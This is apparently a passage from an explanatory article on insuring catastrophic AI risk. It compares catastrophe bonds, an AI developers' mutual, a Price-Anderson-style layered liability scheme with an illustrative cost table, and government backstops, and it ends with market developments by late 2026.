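Trout and colleagues reply that catastrophe bonds can't replace safety standards, underwriting and audits. Investors won't buy the bonds until someone has assessed the risk, which is expensive when the product is complicated and the developer holds most of the information. The bonds are also an expensive form of cover, because investors must set aside the full potential payout, whereas a reinsurer can use the same capital to support several policies. Catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

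The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Weil is one of that report's many co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it, and his proposal with Reti also depends on audits and safety ratings. The question is whether a market price would add anything to those ratings. Investors with no other information will mostly repeat the rating, but they might correct it if they hire their own experts.

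Trout and colleagues think a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, is a promising way to cover the largest AI risks. AI developers would insure one another, as American nuclear operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a stronger case for a mutual. The members could lend it their engineers, which would reduce the knowledge gap that makes bonds hard to price. They would also share the benefit of safety research, and each would have a reason to watch the others.

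But a mutual with five members can't spread a loss very widely. If they shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million, and one flaw common to all their models could produce five claims at once. Its prices would also be less useful to outsiders than those of a bond, because its members would set the premiums they pay. The article suggests requiring a high financial-strength rating, which would make it harder for members to agree on premiums that were too low.

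### The three layers of nuclear liability

Price-Anderson, the 1957 American law on nuclear accidents, combines private insurance, shared industry liability and a government backstop. According to figures Trout and colleagues take from a 2021 official report, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, the nuclear industry collectively about the next $13 billion, and the government the rest. In a $20 billion accident, insurers would pay about $0.5 billion, the industry $13 billion and the government $6.5 billion.

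Suppose an AI scheme used the same layers, and that each year there were a 2% chance of a $1 billion accident, a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion one and a 0.05% chance of a $200 billion one. The last column shows what would happen if the largest accident were ten times as likely.

| Who pays | Expected cost per year | If the largest accident is ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $13 million | $15 million |
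| AI developers together | $64 million | $123 million |
| Government | $93 million | $933 million |

Private insurers would mainly have to estimate how often serious accidents of any size happen. Their price would barely change if the worst accident became ten times as likely, so a regulator couldn't use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Developers would have to judge how safe their rivals were, because they would share the cost of a rival's accident. Benjamin Gil Friedman makes a similar proposal in Lawfare, in which other AI firms would share any damages that the firm responsible for an accident can't pay.

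The government would have to estimate the rarest losses, which would have no market price. It might have better evidence than anyone else, since it can test models using classified information. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from those tests. They also point out that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, but no accident has reached the government's layer, so the profit doesn't show that the government charges enough.

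### Do insurers reduce risk or only move it?

Insured people may take less care because someone else will pay, which is called moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it with deductibles, inspections, safety conditions and lower premiums for careful customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Sometimes they clearly do, as when car insurers lobbied the government to require airbags. Critics point to insurers that instead encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information.

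The article finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals. Studies also show that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses, because no competitor can take a customer they have made safer. These findings favor a single AI mutual but don't prove that it would work. Industries that form mutuals may already be unusually good at cooperating on safety. The article also warns that a monopoly insurer may want to keep safety standards low where courts judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry.

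Its preferred law would require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and wouldn't let them buy it from their own captive insurers. But Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement suggests that the largest developers could pay a $2 billion claim themselves. The insurance wouldn't make them bear losses larger than they could pay, so most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

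Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers, given their record in cyber insurance, can tell which AI companies are safer. The article concedes that this will be hard but argues that insurers can still require particular safeguards and charge according to a company's size and the industries it serves. That would discourage developers from expanding too fast. But a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would pay the same premium, so the price wouldn't show which was more dangerous.

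Government backstops can weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent losses. Under the terrorism backstop, insurers pay only 20% of losses above their deductible. If a safety measure would prevent $1 million of expected losses in that range, it saves the insurer $200,000, so an insurer considering only its own costs wouldn't spend more than that. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) are more favourable, arguing that the programme tries to keep insurers careful by making them bear part of the loss. They also note that the Treasury must recover much of its spending after smaller disasters. But the Treasury does this through a surcharge on commercial policies generally, so a careless insurer's customers pay no more than a careful one's.

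### Bonds and backstops by late 2026

No developer appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond by October 2026. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) describes AI as a future factor for this market. Even cyber bonds had become scarce, with none sold that year in the main format for large institutional investors. Evans attributes this to wider conditions in insurance and reinsurance. In Mondaq, Adderley says sponsors are combining familiar risks, such as property and cyber, rather than introducing entirely new ones.

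The investment manager Man Group said in July that existing cyber catastrophe bonds could withstand the turbulence around Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Luca Albertini of the fund manager Leadenhall said in September that investors would need the right fund structures before taking on cyber, AI and data-centre risks (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*). Data-centre risks are the most likely of these to reach the market soon, but the bonds would mostly cover hurricanes and earthquakes at first, so their prices would mainly reflect investors' concern about natural disasters rather than AI.

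*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes linking a developer's borrowing costs to how harmful and unpredictable its present systems are. Developers don't appear to have formed a mutual insurer, nor Congress to have created a federal backstop for AI losses. Carpenter and his co-authors doubt that insurers or bond investors have the loss data they need, and want the government to start with yearly AI disaster scenarios like the Treasury's terrorism exercise. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, less than the premium Reti and Weil expect a single developer to pay.
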